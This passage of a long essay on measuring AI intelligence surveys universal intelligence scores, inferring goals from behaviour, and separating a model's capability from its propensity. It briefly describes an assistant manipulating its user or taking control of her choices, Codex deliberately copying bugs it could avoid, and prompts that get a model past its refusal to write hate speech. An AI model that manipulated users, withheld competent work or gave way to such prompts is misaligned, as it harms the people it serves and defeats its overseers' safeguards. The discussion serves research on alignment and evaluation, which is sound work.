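An agent that acts at random gets a low score because it misses even the simplest patterns. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low because it can only play chess, a fairly complex environment with little weight in the sum. A basic learning program that records which actions have earned rewards, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher. A program that also remembers its previous action does better still, since it can handle an environment that rewards only alternating between two buttons. Planning ahead also raises the score. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where climbing earns nothing and sliding down earns more than resting at the bottom, so an agent that considers only the next reward never climbs.

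AIXI, the ideal agent that Armstrong used in his defence of the orthogonality thesis, gets the highest possible score because it maximizes expected reward using the same weights as the formula. Genewein and colleagues point out that other agents can beat AIXI in particular environments, but none can beat its weighted average. Nobody can compute the score exactly, even for simple agents, because no program can calculate K for every environment.

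Legg and Hutter's measure scores how well an agent serves whatever goal it is given. Bostrom's definition also concerns skill at reaching goals, but it allows the agent to have its own goal. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, the delivery planner has almost no intelligence, no matter what rate its user types in, because it does only one kind of job. A system that sticks to its user's values when the environment rewards something else will also score lower, even if it is good at many kinds of job.

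### An agent that ignores the reward

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) extended the framework to include punishments, or negative rewards. The effect is easiest to see with two environments, each with a weight of one half. An agent plays two rounds and moves left or right in each. In the first environment, moving left earns a reward of +0.5 and moving right earns −0.5. In the second, the signs are swapped. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in.

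| Agent | Total when left pays | Total when right pays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries left, then follows the reward | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Always goes left | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Tries left, then seeks punishment | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

The first agent does as well as any agent could. Its first move is a guess, worth 0 on average, and it always wins the second round. The second agent goes left because its user wants it to. It serves her perfectly, but by this measure it has no intelligence, and it scores the same as an agent that tosses a coin for every move.

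The third agent is what Alexander and Hutter call the dual of the first. An agent's dual does whatever the original would do if it mistook every reward for a punishment of the same size, and every punishment for a reward. An environment has a dual as well, which has the same dynamics but pays the opposite amounts. If π* is the dual of π, and μ* is the dual of μ, then

V(π*, μ*) = −V(π, μ)

because the two agents make the same moves and receive opposite payments. To get from single environments to the overall score, Alexander and Hutter need a condition on the reference machine: the shortest programs for an environment and its dual must be equally long. The two environments then have the same weight, and adding up the whole sum gives their symmetry theorem:

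Υ(π*) = −Υ(π)

An agent that ignores rewards acts the same way when the rewards change sign, so it is its own dual. Its score must then equal the negative of itself, so it must be 0.

The result depends on the condition. Without it, a very simple environment could give every agent a reward of +1 whatever it did, while its dual took a long program to describe. The first environment could then outweigh all the others, and even agents that ignore rewards would score above zero. Alexander and Hutter show how to turn any reference machine into one that meets the condition, by starting every program with a bit that determines whether the rewards are reversed. They consider this natural because it is only a convention that positive numbers are good.

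The theorem gives a score of 0 to any agent that ignores rewards, including skilled agents as well as the one that always goes left in the two-round game. An agent ignores rewards, in Alexander and Hutter's sense, if its choices never depend on them, though it may still use everything else it observes. A robot might read traffic reports, learn the streets and plan a whole day of deliveries for its owner while ignoring the reward signal, and it would score exactly 0. If the owner then told it that each unit of reward was worth a euro to her, it might collect rewards expertly. Its score would rise although it had not become any cleverer, so the score depends on what an agent is inclined to do as well as what it can do.

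### Getting every answer wrong

Successfully minimizing reward takes as much skill as maximizing it. Leike and Hutter (2015) make this point in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* about Legg and Hutter's original intelligence scale, on which rewards run from 0 to 1. Replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns an agent that minimizes reward into one that maximizes it. The lowest possible score therefore belongs to a reward-minimizing version of AIXI, which they call AIXI's twin sister, even though it plans just as well as AIXI.

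Alexander and Hutter suggest that the absolute value of the score, which drops the minus sign, might be a fairer measure of intelligence. They compare a punishment-seeking agent to someone who gets every question wrong on a true-or-false IQ test. A person guessing on 20 questions would get them all wrong about once in a million attempts, so someone who does it almost certainly knows the answers. They also quote Socrates, who argued that an ignorant person trying to lie would sometimes tell the truth by accident. An examiner who took the absolute value of a negative score would be assuming that the agent wanted punishment and was good at getting it. Alexander and Hutter note that this fits the orthogonality thesis better, since an agent could be equally intelligent whether it sought reward or punishment.

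Alexander and Hutter don't choose between the two measures. In their view, the ordinary score measures performance, and its absolute value measures how consistently an agent can push rewards towards one extreme. The owner of an agent with a negative score could get good results from it by reversing the rewards, if she knew the score was negative. But they describe a reference machine that meets their condition and for which no program can reliably work out the sign of an agent's score. They leave open whether any machine that meets the condition avoids this problem.

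Taking the absolute value raises the punishment seeker's score in the two-round game to 0.5. It doesn't help the agent that always goes left, which is like a candidate who answers "true" to every question and gets half of them right. It also doesn't help an agent that tosses a coin before each game to decide whether to seek reward or punishment. That agent is fully competent in every game, but its positive and negative results cancel out. The absolute value therefore allows for only two goals, reward and its opposite, and leaves out most of what a user might want.

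### Which environments count most

A measure of intelligence that averages over many goals still contains a goal. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) proves that, for a large class of performance-based measures, there is a single environment in which every agent's expected reward equals its intelligence score. In the two-round game, a fair coin toss at the start of this environment decides whether left or right is rewarded. The three agents' expected rewards are +0.5, 0 and −0.5, the same as their scores. An agent that scores well on the measure is therefore good at one particular job, finding out which direction is rewarded and going there.

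The weights determine what the job is. If going left were rewarded nine times out of ten, the agent that always goes left would score 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, close behind the reward follower at 0.9. If going right were rewarded nine times out of ten, the same agent would score −0.8 without having changed.

In Legg and Hutter's formula, the reference machine determines the weights. Replacing one machine with another changes each environment's complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. But a 20-bit change is enough to alter a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change which of two agents scores higher. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines are simple.

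In a later paper, Jan Leike and Hutter show how large the effect can be. They imagine an environment in which the first action AIXI would take leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001 and every agent that begins differently scores at least 0.999. They also prove that for any policy a computer can follow, even doing nothing, some choice of machine brings the policy's score as close to the maximum as one likes. They do this by putting most of the weight on an environment that gives no further reward once an agent departs from that policy. They conclude that the measure is subjective.

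Leike and Hutter call these contrived machines unnatural, but they report that no attempt to define what makes a machine natural has succeeded. The problem may be milder in practice. Legg and Joel Veness turned the formula into a working test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They generated random programs on a simple reference machine, used them as environments, and averaged each agent's results. The agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and small changes to the machine made no qualitative difference. This is encouraging, but they tried only one basic machine design.

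Even with a sensible machine, the score depends almost entirely on simple environments, those with a complexity of 100 bits or less. Almost all environments are more complex than that, as Alexander observes in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), and a user's kitchen or tax return presumably is too. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Genewein and colleagues also mention the criticism that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in this one. They add that narrowing the range requires strong assumptions about which worlds matter.

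Alexander and Hutter see an advantage in this freedom. To measure chess intelligence, one can choose a reference machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs. Similarly, an engineer could give most of the weight to the situations one user meets and the results she wants. Tuning a system to her could then raise its score under those weights and lower it under weights chosen for somebody else. The retrained courier robot may therefore have become more intelligent by one choice of weights and less so by another, and the formula does not determine which choice is right.

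### Scoring an agent by its own goal

An examiner could instead ask how well an agent achieves what it wants. Yudkowsky proposed a measure of this kind in a 2008 essay, *Measuring Optimization Power*. The examiner ranks all the possible outcomes in the agent's own order of preference, and counts how many are at least as good as the one it achieved. The score, in bits, is

log₂(number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)

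An agent that gets its second-best outcome out of eight scores log₂(8 ÷ 2) = 2 bits, and one that gets the best scores 3 bits. Each extra bit means that half as many outcomes are at least as good as the one the agent got.

The two-round game has four possible sequences of moves. The agent that always goes left produces the one sequence that meets its goal, so it scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits in both environments. The reward follower also scores 2 bits when left is rewarded, because it gets its best outcome. When right is rewarded, its total is 0, and three of the four sequences are at least that good, so it scores only about 0.4 bits. Its average is therefore 1.2 bits. The punishment seeker has the same average, with its scores in the two environments swapped.

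| Agent | Average reward | Absolute value | Bits by its own goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries left, then follows the reward | +0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Tries left, then seeks punishment | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

This measure treats reward seekers and punishment seekers equally, as the orthogonality thesis suggests it should. But the agent that always goes left now scores highest, even though it is the only one of the three that never has to learn anything. In a game of 100 rounds, it would score 100 bits for following the same simple rule. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such measures, has a similar worry about someone who is maximally happy watching television at home. That person gets exactly what he wants every day, but the commenter hesitates to credit him with much optimization power.

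Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay gave other examples. Printing ten million identical digits, each 0 or 1, scores 9,999,999 bits, because only two of the possible strings qualify. Writing a pleasant song and printing it as a music file is much harder but scores less, because many songs would qualify. Yudkowsky replied that the first task would be harder for a mind that could only try strings at random, and that people find it easy because they see at once that a short program can print the digits. Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads. It can score about 1 bit at most, even if it vaporizes the coin and builds a Dyson sphere to power its search for any sign that the coin survived.

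The size of the target is therefore a poor guide to the skill needed to hit it. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" rather than as a number of bits in a single domain. His definition also takes account of the resources an agent uses and the variety of problems it can solve, so the agent that can only go left would score lower. But someone then has to choose the problems and decide how much each one counts, as in Legg and Hutter's formula.

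Yudkowsky's measure also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers ways to include this by using utilities instead of a ranking. In one proposal, an action's extra bits equal its extra expected utility, so doubling every utility doubles the difference in score without changing any choice. In another, which measures utility from the worst outcome, adding a disaster with no chance of happening can make the score as low as one likes. The review did not find a fully satisfactory measure.

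Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, presents the choice between scoring agents by external rewards and by internal ones as a dilemma. In the Stanford marshmallow experiment, children could eat a treat at once or wait and get more. A child who dislikes marshmallows has no reason to wait, so the test is a poor measure of her ability to plan. External rewards are unfair to agents that don't want them. Internal rewards, which an agent feels or computes itself, avoid this problem, but they are hard to measure in people and hard to compare between a person and a machine.

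A pure prediction test needs no rewards, but it still assumes that the agent is trying to be right. Alexander and Hutter note that an agent that mispredicts on purpose does worse than one that guesses blindly. Chen thinks predictive ability is a promising basis for a definition of intelligence, but adds the ability to benefit from one's predictions, and what counts as a benefit depends on what the agent or its user wants.

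Scoring an agent by its own goal also requires the examiner to know that goal. Yudkowsky asks how anyone could tell that a random-looking series of 30 coin tosses was not exactly what some mind had wanted. One way around this is to state a goal in advance, as *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) does. It tests how useful a known utility function is for predicting what an agent does, which measures how far the agent's behaviour is directed at that function more than how skilled the agent is.

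The stated goal can also belong to someone other than the agent. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a 1995 paper, separates the utility function from both the agent and the environment. The function assigns a value to each possible history of the world and defines the problem the agent's designer has to solve, whether or not the agent represents the function internally. The agent that always goes left gets the highest possible score under the utility function of the user who wants to go left and the lowest under that of a user who wants to go right.

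An engineer could test the courier robot this way before and after retraining, each time using one utility function for saving time and another for saving money. Suppose the retrained robot saves more money but less time. The engineer knows which user it now suits better, but cannot tell from the scores whether it has forgotten the shortcuts or only stopped taking them.

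## Can an observer tell a system's goal from its ability?

Suppose the delivery planner sends a driver along route C, which is slower and more expensive than route B. The planner may be faulty, or the driver may like the scenery on route C and the planner may be taking that into account. At 1 euro a minute, route C costs her 12 euros more than route A in time and money. But if the view is worth 15 euros to her, the planner chose well.

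Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no number of trips is enough for an observer to tell the planner's goal from its ability, unless the observer assumes something about how well it plans or what it is for. They are mainly interested in whether an AI system could learn what a person values by watching what she does. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because it starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it.

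### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a pair (p, R). R is a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy π:

p(R) = π

The reward function R is the agent's objective. The planner contains all the agent's skill and failings, such as forgetfulness, false beliefs and bad habits of reasoning. A planner and a reward function fit a policy if the planner, given that reward function, produces exactly that policy.

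To make the observer's job as easy as possible, they assume she knows the agent's surroundings and its whole policy, so she can already predict what it would do in every situation. She only has to divide the policy into a planner and a reward function.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner produces the same policy whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any goal. For example, a nurse's whole career of helping patients is consistent with the goal of harming them, if we assume she is bad enough at achieving it.

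Armstrong and Mindermann call the most extreme explanations degenerate. For a planner that always takes route C, there are three of them:

| Planner | What each route is worth | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for every route | Takes C whatever the rewards are |
| Greedy | 1 for C, 0 for the others | Takes the route with the highest reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for C, 0 for the others | Takes the route with the lowest reward |

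The three planners would produce the same record of trips, even though the indifferent planner has nothing to gain or lose, the greedy planner never makes a mistake, and the anti-greedy planner always makes the worst possible choice.

The anti-greedy planner is less far-fetched than it looks. Route C has the highest total for both of the users in the earlier example, so a programmer who typed "highest" instead of "lowest" would have built a planner that picks it. This faulty planner would make the same choices as a perfect one working for somebody who wanted to waste as much time and money as possible. Closing roads or changing tolls would not help to distinguish them, because both would pick the most expensive route every time. In general, if −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, then

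(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

so reversing both the planner and the goal leaves the behaviour unchanged.

### The cost of not knowing

An assistant that acts for someone without knowing her reward function risks regret, the difference between what she gets and what she would have got from the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret for some reward function is at least half the worst possible regret for any policy and any reward function.

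A single choice between two options shows where the half comes from. If one option is worth 1 to the user and the other −1, the wrong choice leaves her 2 worse off than the right one. An assistant that always takes the first option could therefore fall short by 2. One that tosses a coin falls short by 1 on average, whichever option is better, and no other rule does better in the worst case.

The bound concerns the worst case among all possible reward functions, including many that no person has. It means that an assistant with no assumptions about its user can't be guaranteed to do much better, but it doesn't imply that assistants will usually do this badly.

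### Choosing the simplest explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor does not pick out the right explanation. "She wants to save money but forgets about tolls" sounds simpler than a list of everything the driver would do in a million situations, but they measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter do.

Start with the shortest program that describes any planner and reward function fitting the policy. Running that planner on that reward function produces the policy. A few extra lines then turn the policy into a degenerate explanation, such as "ignore the reward and do this" or "give 1 point for doing this". So the degenerate explanations are never much longer than the shortest one. Reversing the planner and the goal adds only a couple of minus signs. (As with Legg and Hutter's formula, a contrived programming language could change the result.)

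However, even a small difference in length can matter a great deal. If the true explanation were the shortest and a degenerate one took 100 bits more, a rule that halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit would favour the true one by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion therefore also depends on the true explanation being considerably longer than the degenerate ones. They argue that it is, but present this as a conjecture.

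Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has to specify how far she falls short of her own goals in every situation. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A program can predict purchases by getting the prices right, but to separate values from mistakes it must also determine how much of each price is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann think this takes information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

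This part of their argument is weaker. An explanation can be very long and still be the shortest one that produces the behaviour. If people's brains contain something like goals and flawed methods of pursuing them, the shortest program might model both, and separating values from mistakes might then add little to its length. But a brain may not divide neatly into these two parts, in which case the shortest program need not either.

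The reversed explanation remains a problem even if the conjecture is false. A needless double negative in a theory of physics does no harm because it leaves the predictions unchanged. An assistant that settled on the reversed explanation of its user would also predict her behavior perfectly, but it would try to give her the opposite of what she wants. The only reason to reject that explanation is that it is a few bits longer.

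Other measures of simplicity don't clearly do better. Armstrong and Mindermann show that similar results hold if the measure counts a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate explanations, but it would probably allow others that split the complexity between them just as arbitrarily.

### Beliefs and desires in decision theory

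Decision theorists have found a similar ambiguity in agents whose choices are perfectly consistent. Many economists have hoped to infer both an agent's probabilities and her utilities from her choices. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage seemed to show how. He proved that if someone's preferences obey certain axioms, they can be represented by only one set of probabilities and one set of utilities, apart from the choice of scale for the utilities.

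Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains that this conclusion is flawed because the probabilities are unique only if we assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state of the world. Suppose someone doesn't mind whether she wins 10 euros if it rains or 10 euros if it stays dry. On Savage's account, she thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. But she might think the chance of rain is one in three and value money twice as much when it rains, because she will want a taxi. The two bets are then worth the same to her, since 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1.

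The same substitution works for any set of bets. If p(s) is the probability of state s and u(x) is the utility of outcome x, then

p(s) × u(x) = q(s) × [p(s) ÷ q(s)] × u(x)

An observer can replace the agent's probabilities p with any other probabilities q that are above zero for every state, as long as she multiplies the utilities in each state s by p(s) ÷ q(s). Every option keeps the same expected utility, so she cannot tell from any of the agent's choices which version is right.

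A natural response is to describe outcomes more fully, so that "10 euros on a wet day" and "10 euros on a dry day" are different outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this creates a difficulty, because Savage's proof needs the agent to have preferences about every way of assigning outcomes to states. If "lemonade in hot weather" is an outcome, the agent must have a preference about an option that gives her lemonade in hot weather when it is cold.

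The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided such impossible options by letting propositions be the objects of both belief and desire. "It will rain" has a probability, and it also has a value, which measures how good or bad it would be as news. In 1966 the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a theorem about when probabilities and values of this kind can represent a person's preferences, but they are even less unique than Savage's. If P and V represent the preferences, so do

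P′(x) = P(x) × (1 + λV(x))

V′(x) = V(x) × (1 + λ) ÷ (1 + λV(x))

where V is 0 for a proposition that is certain to be true, and λ is any number within a range that depends on how good and bad the possible news is. Take someone who cares only about whether it rains:

| λ | Probability of rain | Value of rain | Probability of dry weather | Value of dry weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |
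| 0.5 | 0.25 | −3 | 0.75 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.75 | −1/3 | 0.25 | 1 |

She may dread rain and think it unlikely, or hardly mind it and think it likely. Every proposition has the same rank in all three rows, including mixed ones such as "it will rain, or it will stay dry and a coin will land heads". So an observer can't even tell from her preferences whether she thinks rain is more likely than not.

This ambiguity troubles economists who believe that preferences are the only attitude behaviour reveals directly. The philosopher James Joyce thinks Jeffrey's theory is right on this point, because reasonable conditions on preferences should not be enough to fix a person's beliefs. He shows that the ambiguity disappears if the theory also includes, as a separate fact, which propositions the person considers more likely than others. An observer could ask the person, though economists who study only choices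 would not count the answer as evidence.

If different combinations of probabilities and utilities can explain the same choices, an observer can't tell from those choices whether an agent forecasts badly or has unusual preferences, even if the choices are perfectly consistent.

### Assuming one part to find the other

Observers can learn much more if they already know either the goal or the planner. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on inferring preferences and beliefs, gives the example of a tennis player serving. An observer can safely assume that she wants to win the game, so her choice of serves can help reveal what she believes about her chances with each.

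*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that does something similar for AI agents. It requires the observer to know the agent's utility function, and the agent to do nearly as well as possible under many small changes to its surroundings, including some that hide information from it. The observer can then use the agent's behaviour to reconstruct an approximate model of the causes and effects that matter to its goal. The closer the agent comes to the best possible performance, the smaller the error in the model.

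Assuming that a system plans rationally helps an observer infer its goal. Its behavior in a single environment may still fit many reward functions, but *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof that behavior in two environments can determine the rewards up to a constant if the effects of actions differ enough between them. Watching experts who plan different distances ahead can also reveal how much they discount the future.

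People are often still learning, so an observer who assumes they already act rationally will misjudge what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies weaker assumptions. One is that a person's average regret shrinks towards zero as she gains experience. Another is that her behaviour approaches a policy that is rational apart from random mistakes. The paper proves that some methods of inferring her preferences work under these assumptions, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

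The same choice between explanations arises with language models. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses games with a partner to separate the utility a model gives to outcomes from the value it gives to actions. The value of an action also depends on how the model plans and what it expects its partner to do. A model that refuses to cooperate may be selfish, or it may expect its partner to cheat.

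### A user's values and a user's mistakes

A system that learns from its user's choices has to decide which of them express her values and which are mistakes. In the earlier example, the bridge on route A closes one day in five. A driver who values a minute at 1 euro takes this route every day because she has never heard of the closures. Her assistant knows about them and assumes that she does too. On average, route A costs 7 euros more than route B and saves only 6 minutes, so the assistant concludes that she values a minute at at least about 1.17 euros. The next week it pays an 11-euro toll to save her 10 minutes, which are worth only 10 euros to her.

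When the assistant learned from the user, it copied her mistake into its objective. It used to recommend route B, and now it recommends route A, which costs her 1 euro more on average in time and money. An engineer who tested the assistant before and after this change would think it had become less capable, but it still has its record of the closures and still does the arithmetic correctly.

To avoid this, the assistant would have to work out that she doesn't know about the bridge. That takes a model of what she has seen, what she remembers and how she reasons, and building one is a capability. Serving her values can therefore take more intelligence than serving the values her choices seem to express.

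Many methods allow for human error by assuming that people are noisily rational: they usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. Occasional wrong turns then have little effect on the result. But the driver makes the same mistake every morning, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that repeated mistakes make these methods give wrong results. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) raises the same concern about preference tuning, which assumes that annotators compare answers rationally and in line with their long-term objectives.

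The same paper cites earlier research showing that human irrationality can also help a system infer rewards if the system models it correctly. For example, if a driver hates tolls more than she thinks she should but still pays one, a system that models this aversion can infer that she must be in a great hurry.

A system that knows its user's values and weaknesses might interfere with her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a person isn't fully rational, a system that only maximizes her reward function gains by taking control of her behaviour. They also consider a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the products and concludes that they like what they bought. They define overriding someone's preferences as putting her in a situation where she does badly by her own reward function. This definition requires the system to know her reward function already.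 It also counts failing to make her perfectly rational as overriding her preferences, and they acknowledge that it doesn't yet capture self-determination.

### Assumptions that people share

People often agree when they judge one another's motives and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone cannot supply them. Nearly everyone would assume that a driver does not want to waste money, which is enough to reject the idea of a perfect planner serving a wasteful user. An AI system could use the same assumptions if engineers could write them down or train it to apply them.

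The agreement is only partial. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People in the same culture disagree too, as they do about a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with 100 lottery tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
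|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| B | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| C | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| D | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer B to A and also prefer C to D. No utility function that depends only on the money can explain both choices, because the last column is the same within each pair, and without it A is identical to C and B to D. Some would call this a mistake. Others would say it reflects a value, because winning nothing is worse when one could have had $2,400 for certain. Armstrong and Mindermann report that when researchers argued for one answer, some participants changed their minds about which choices were rational. An assistant that asked such a person to separate her values from her mistakes could get different answers at different times.

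### Evidence from inside the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem uses only behaviour, but an observer may also be able to look inside the agent. They imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently. Her full house beats anything he could hold except four tens, and she calls instead of folding. She may want the money and think that four tens are very unlikely. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has four tens.

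They then write a short program for each version of Alice. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. The other estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call in this hand, but anyone who reads the programs can see which Alice wants money.

This works only if the labels in the program are accurate. A variable named "chance of winning" might store something else, and a brain has no labels. Researchers need experiments to learn whether they can find goals inside a trained neural network.

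Knowing how a system was built also helps. The programmer of the delivery planner knows that it adds up time and money and has no data about scenery, so if it picks route C, she can be fairly sure it has a fault. A trained system's history is weaker evidence, because the system may not have the goal it was trained toward. Armstrong and Mindermann make this point about people. Some researchers try to explain human biases as efficient ways of reaching goals in the environments where humans evolved, but people's goals differ from evolution's.

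### Is there a fact of the matter?

The theorem shows that many pairs of planner and reward function fit the same behaviour, but this doesn't mean that they all describe the agent equally well or that agents have no real goals. Alice's two programs, for example, are different even if they lead to the same move.

Philosophers disagree about whether there is always a real difference between two explanations that fit all the same preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an agent whose preferences fit a probability function and a utility function need not actually have either, since other representations also fit. One response is that having certain beliefs and desires is nothing more than having the matching preferences, so the two explanations may not disagree about anything real. Another is that facts about belief hold independently of preference and make some representations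 better than others. The representation theorem is compatible with both views.

For the courier robot, at least part of the question has a definite answer. Its memory either still contains the shortcuts in a form it could use or doesn't, even if its deliveries since the retraining don't show which.

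## How do AI researchers separate what a model cannot do from what it does not do?

AI researchers define a system's capability by testing what it can do after a slight change. For example, the engineer who retrained the courier robot to save money could reward it for speed again to see whether it still has the old shortcuts. If it returns to its old times within an afternoon, it had probably kept them. If it needs as long as it did the first time, they were probably gone.

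Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not rule out tests that retrain the model, because the observer in their theorem never changes the agent. Two robots that behave identically now may still respond differently to the same retraining.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) contrasts capability with propensity, which is what a system tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) offers a statistical model of propensity. Researchers need a more exact definition of capability to settle an argument about a particular model.

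### Codex and the buggy examples

In 2021 OpenAI introduced Codex, a language model that writes computer programs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) asked in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* whether Codex's bad programs came from a lack of skill. They call a model intent-misaligned if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, even though it can output A and can tell when the user wants A and when she wants B. A model that cannot output A is incompetent rather than intent-misaligned.

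Some AI researchers do not fully define "capable", but they list two conditions, either of which is enough to call a model capable of a task. The first is that someone can get the model to do the task with a better prompt, with fine-tuning on much less data than the original training used, or with some other technique that draws on hidden abilities without adding new ones. The second is that the model can do another task that requires the first. For example, a model that can correct spelling mistakes must be able to detect them.

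Codex had learned to continue code in the style of what came before, so Chen and colleagues expected it to follow bad code with more bad code. They wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one count, for each of 30 programming problems. Then they tested Codex on 158 problems, placing three solved examples before each one. Codex wrote worse programs when the examples contained bugs than when they were correct, and this gap was wider for larger models. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

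The results with correct examples show that Codex could do better. It is less certain that Codex could also recognize what the user wanted, because Chen and colleagues assumed that a little training would teach it to recognize the instruction. They also considered whether the bugs had made Codex less able to write correct code, but thought this unlikely because the public code it was trained on is full of similar bugs. Codex is far weaker than current models, but the design of the experiment is still useful because the weights stay the same throughout. The experiment also suggests that users who show an assistant their own code so that it will match their style might get code that repeats their mistakes.

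### Quick tuning

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) provisionally defines a model as capable of a task in a given setting if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well there, relative to learning the task from scratch. Tuning can mean writing a new prompt or fine-tuning on a small amount of data.

Researchers define a model's goals as the capabilities it shows by default. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without any tuning. The model doesn't need to represent the goal internally, and its behaviour can be consistent with several goals at once. Oddly, this means that a chess program that loses every game does not have the goal of winning, however hard its programmer tried to give it that goal.

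Shah and colleagues illustrate the definitions with an assistant that books flights. It scores each journey with a weighted sum of the cost, the number of stops and whether it includes a night flight, and it picks the journey with the highest score. The traveller's weights are −1 for cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night. The assistant looks for weights that reproduce her past bookings and happens to settle on 1, −5 and 2.

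| Journey | Cost | Stops | Night flight | Score with her weights | Score with the assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past, booked | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| Past, rejected | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| Past, rejected | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| New, cheap | 4 | 0 | No | −4 | 4 |
| New, expensive | 9 | 0 | Yes | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights favour the journey she booked, because it was the only one without a stop. If she later has to choose between the two new journeys, the assistant will book the expensive night flight.

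Changing the assistant's three weights would fix this, so it was already capable of serving her. It is just as capable of always booking the most expensive journey, which it would do with weights of 1, 0 and 0. However, it is not capable of choosing the journey with the fewest daytime flights, whatever its weights, because it doesn't count daytime flights. Someone would have to add that feature.

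"Quick tuning" has a clear meaning here because each of the three numbers does. In a language model with billions of weights, nobody can simply find the weight for cost and change its sign, and Shah and colleagues admit that what counts as quick tuning is "a thorny question".

### Success when the model tries

Philosophers have another definition of ability, which dates to the early twentieth century. Under this definition, a person who would swim if she tried is able to swim. Some philosophers now apply this idea to language models, so they have to explain what it means for a model to try.

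On one account, a model can do a task if there are some background conditions under which its output reliably succeeds, across many examples of the task, whenever the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at the task. The background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method for selecting each token. An output counts as directed at the task if it changes when the question changes in a way that matters to the task, and stays the same when the change doesn't matter.

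Suppose a model answers 42 when someone asks for 17 + 25. If it was adding, its answer should go up by one when the question changes to 17 + 26, and stay the same when "plus" replaces the sign. A model whose prompt tells it to answer 42 to every question fails the first check, so its correct answer isn't evidence that it can add. A model that always gives a total one too high passes both checks. It is trying to add and failing, a case that can't be described using Shah and colleagues' definition of a goal.

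Shah and colleagues define a model as capable of a task if it responds quickly to tuning for that task. On the conditional account, tuning instead produces a new model, whose success is only indirect evidence of what the old one could do.

On the conditional account, preference tuning may change how often a model attempts something without changing how well it does when it tries. A model trained to refuse requests for hate speech may write it as fluently as before once a prompt gets past the refusal. The account is harder to apply to a model trained so thoroughly that no prompt can get it to try. Such a model might still succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. Defenders of the account can reply that an ability also requires that some action practically available to the model would lead to success.

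### What light tuning can add or remove

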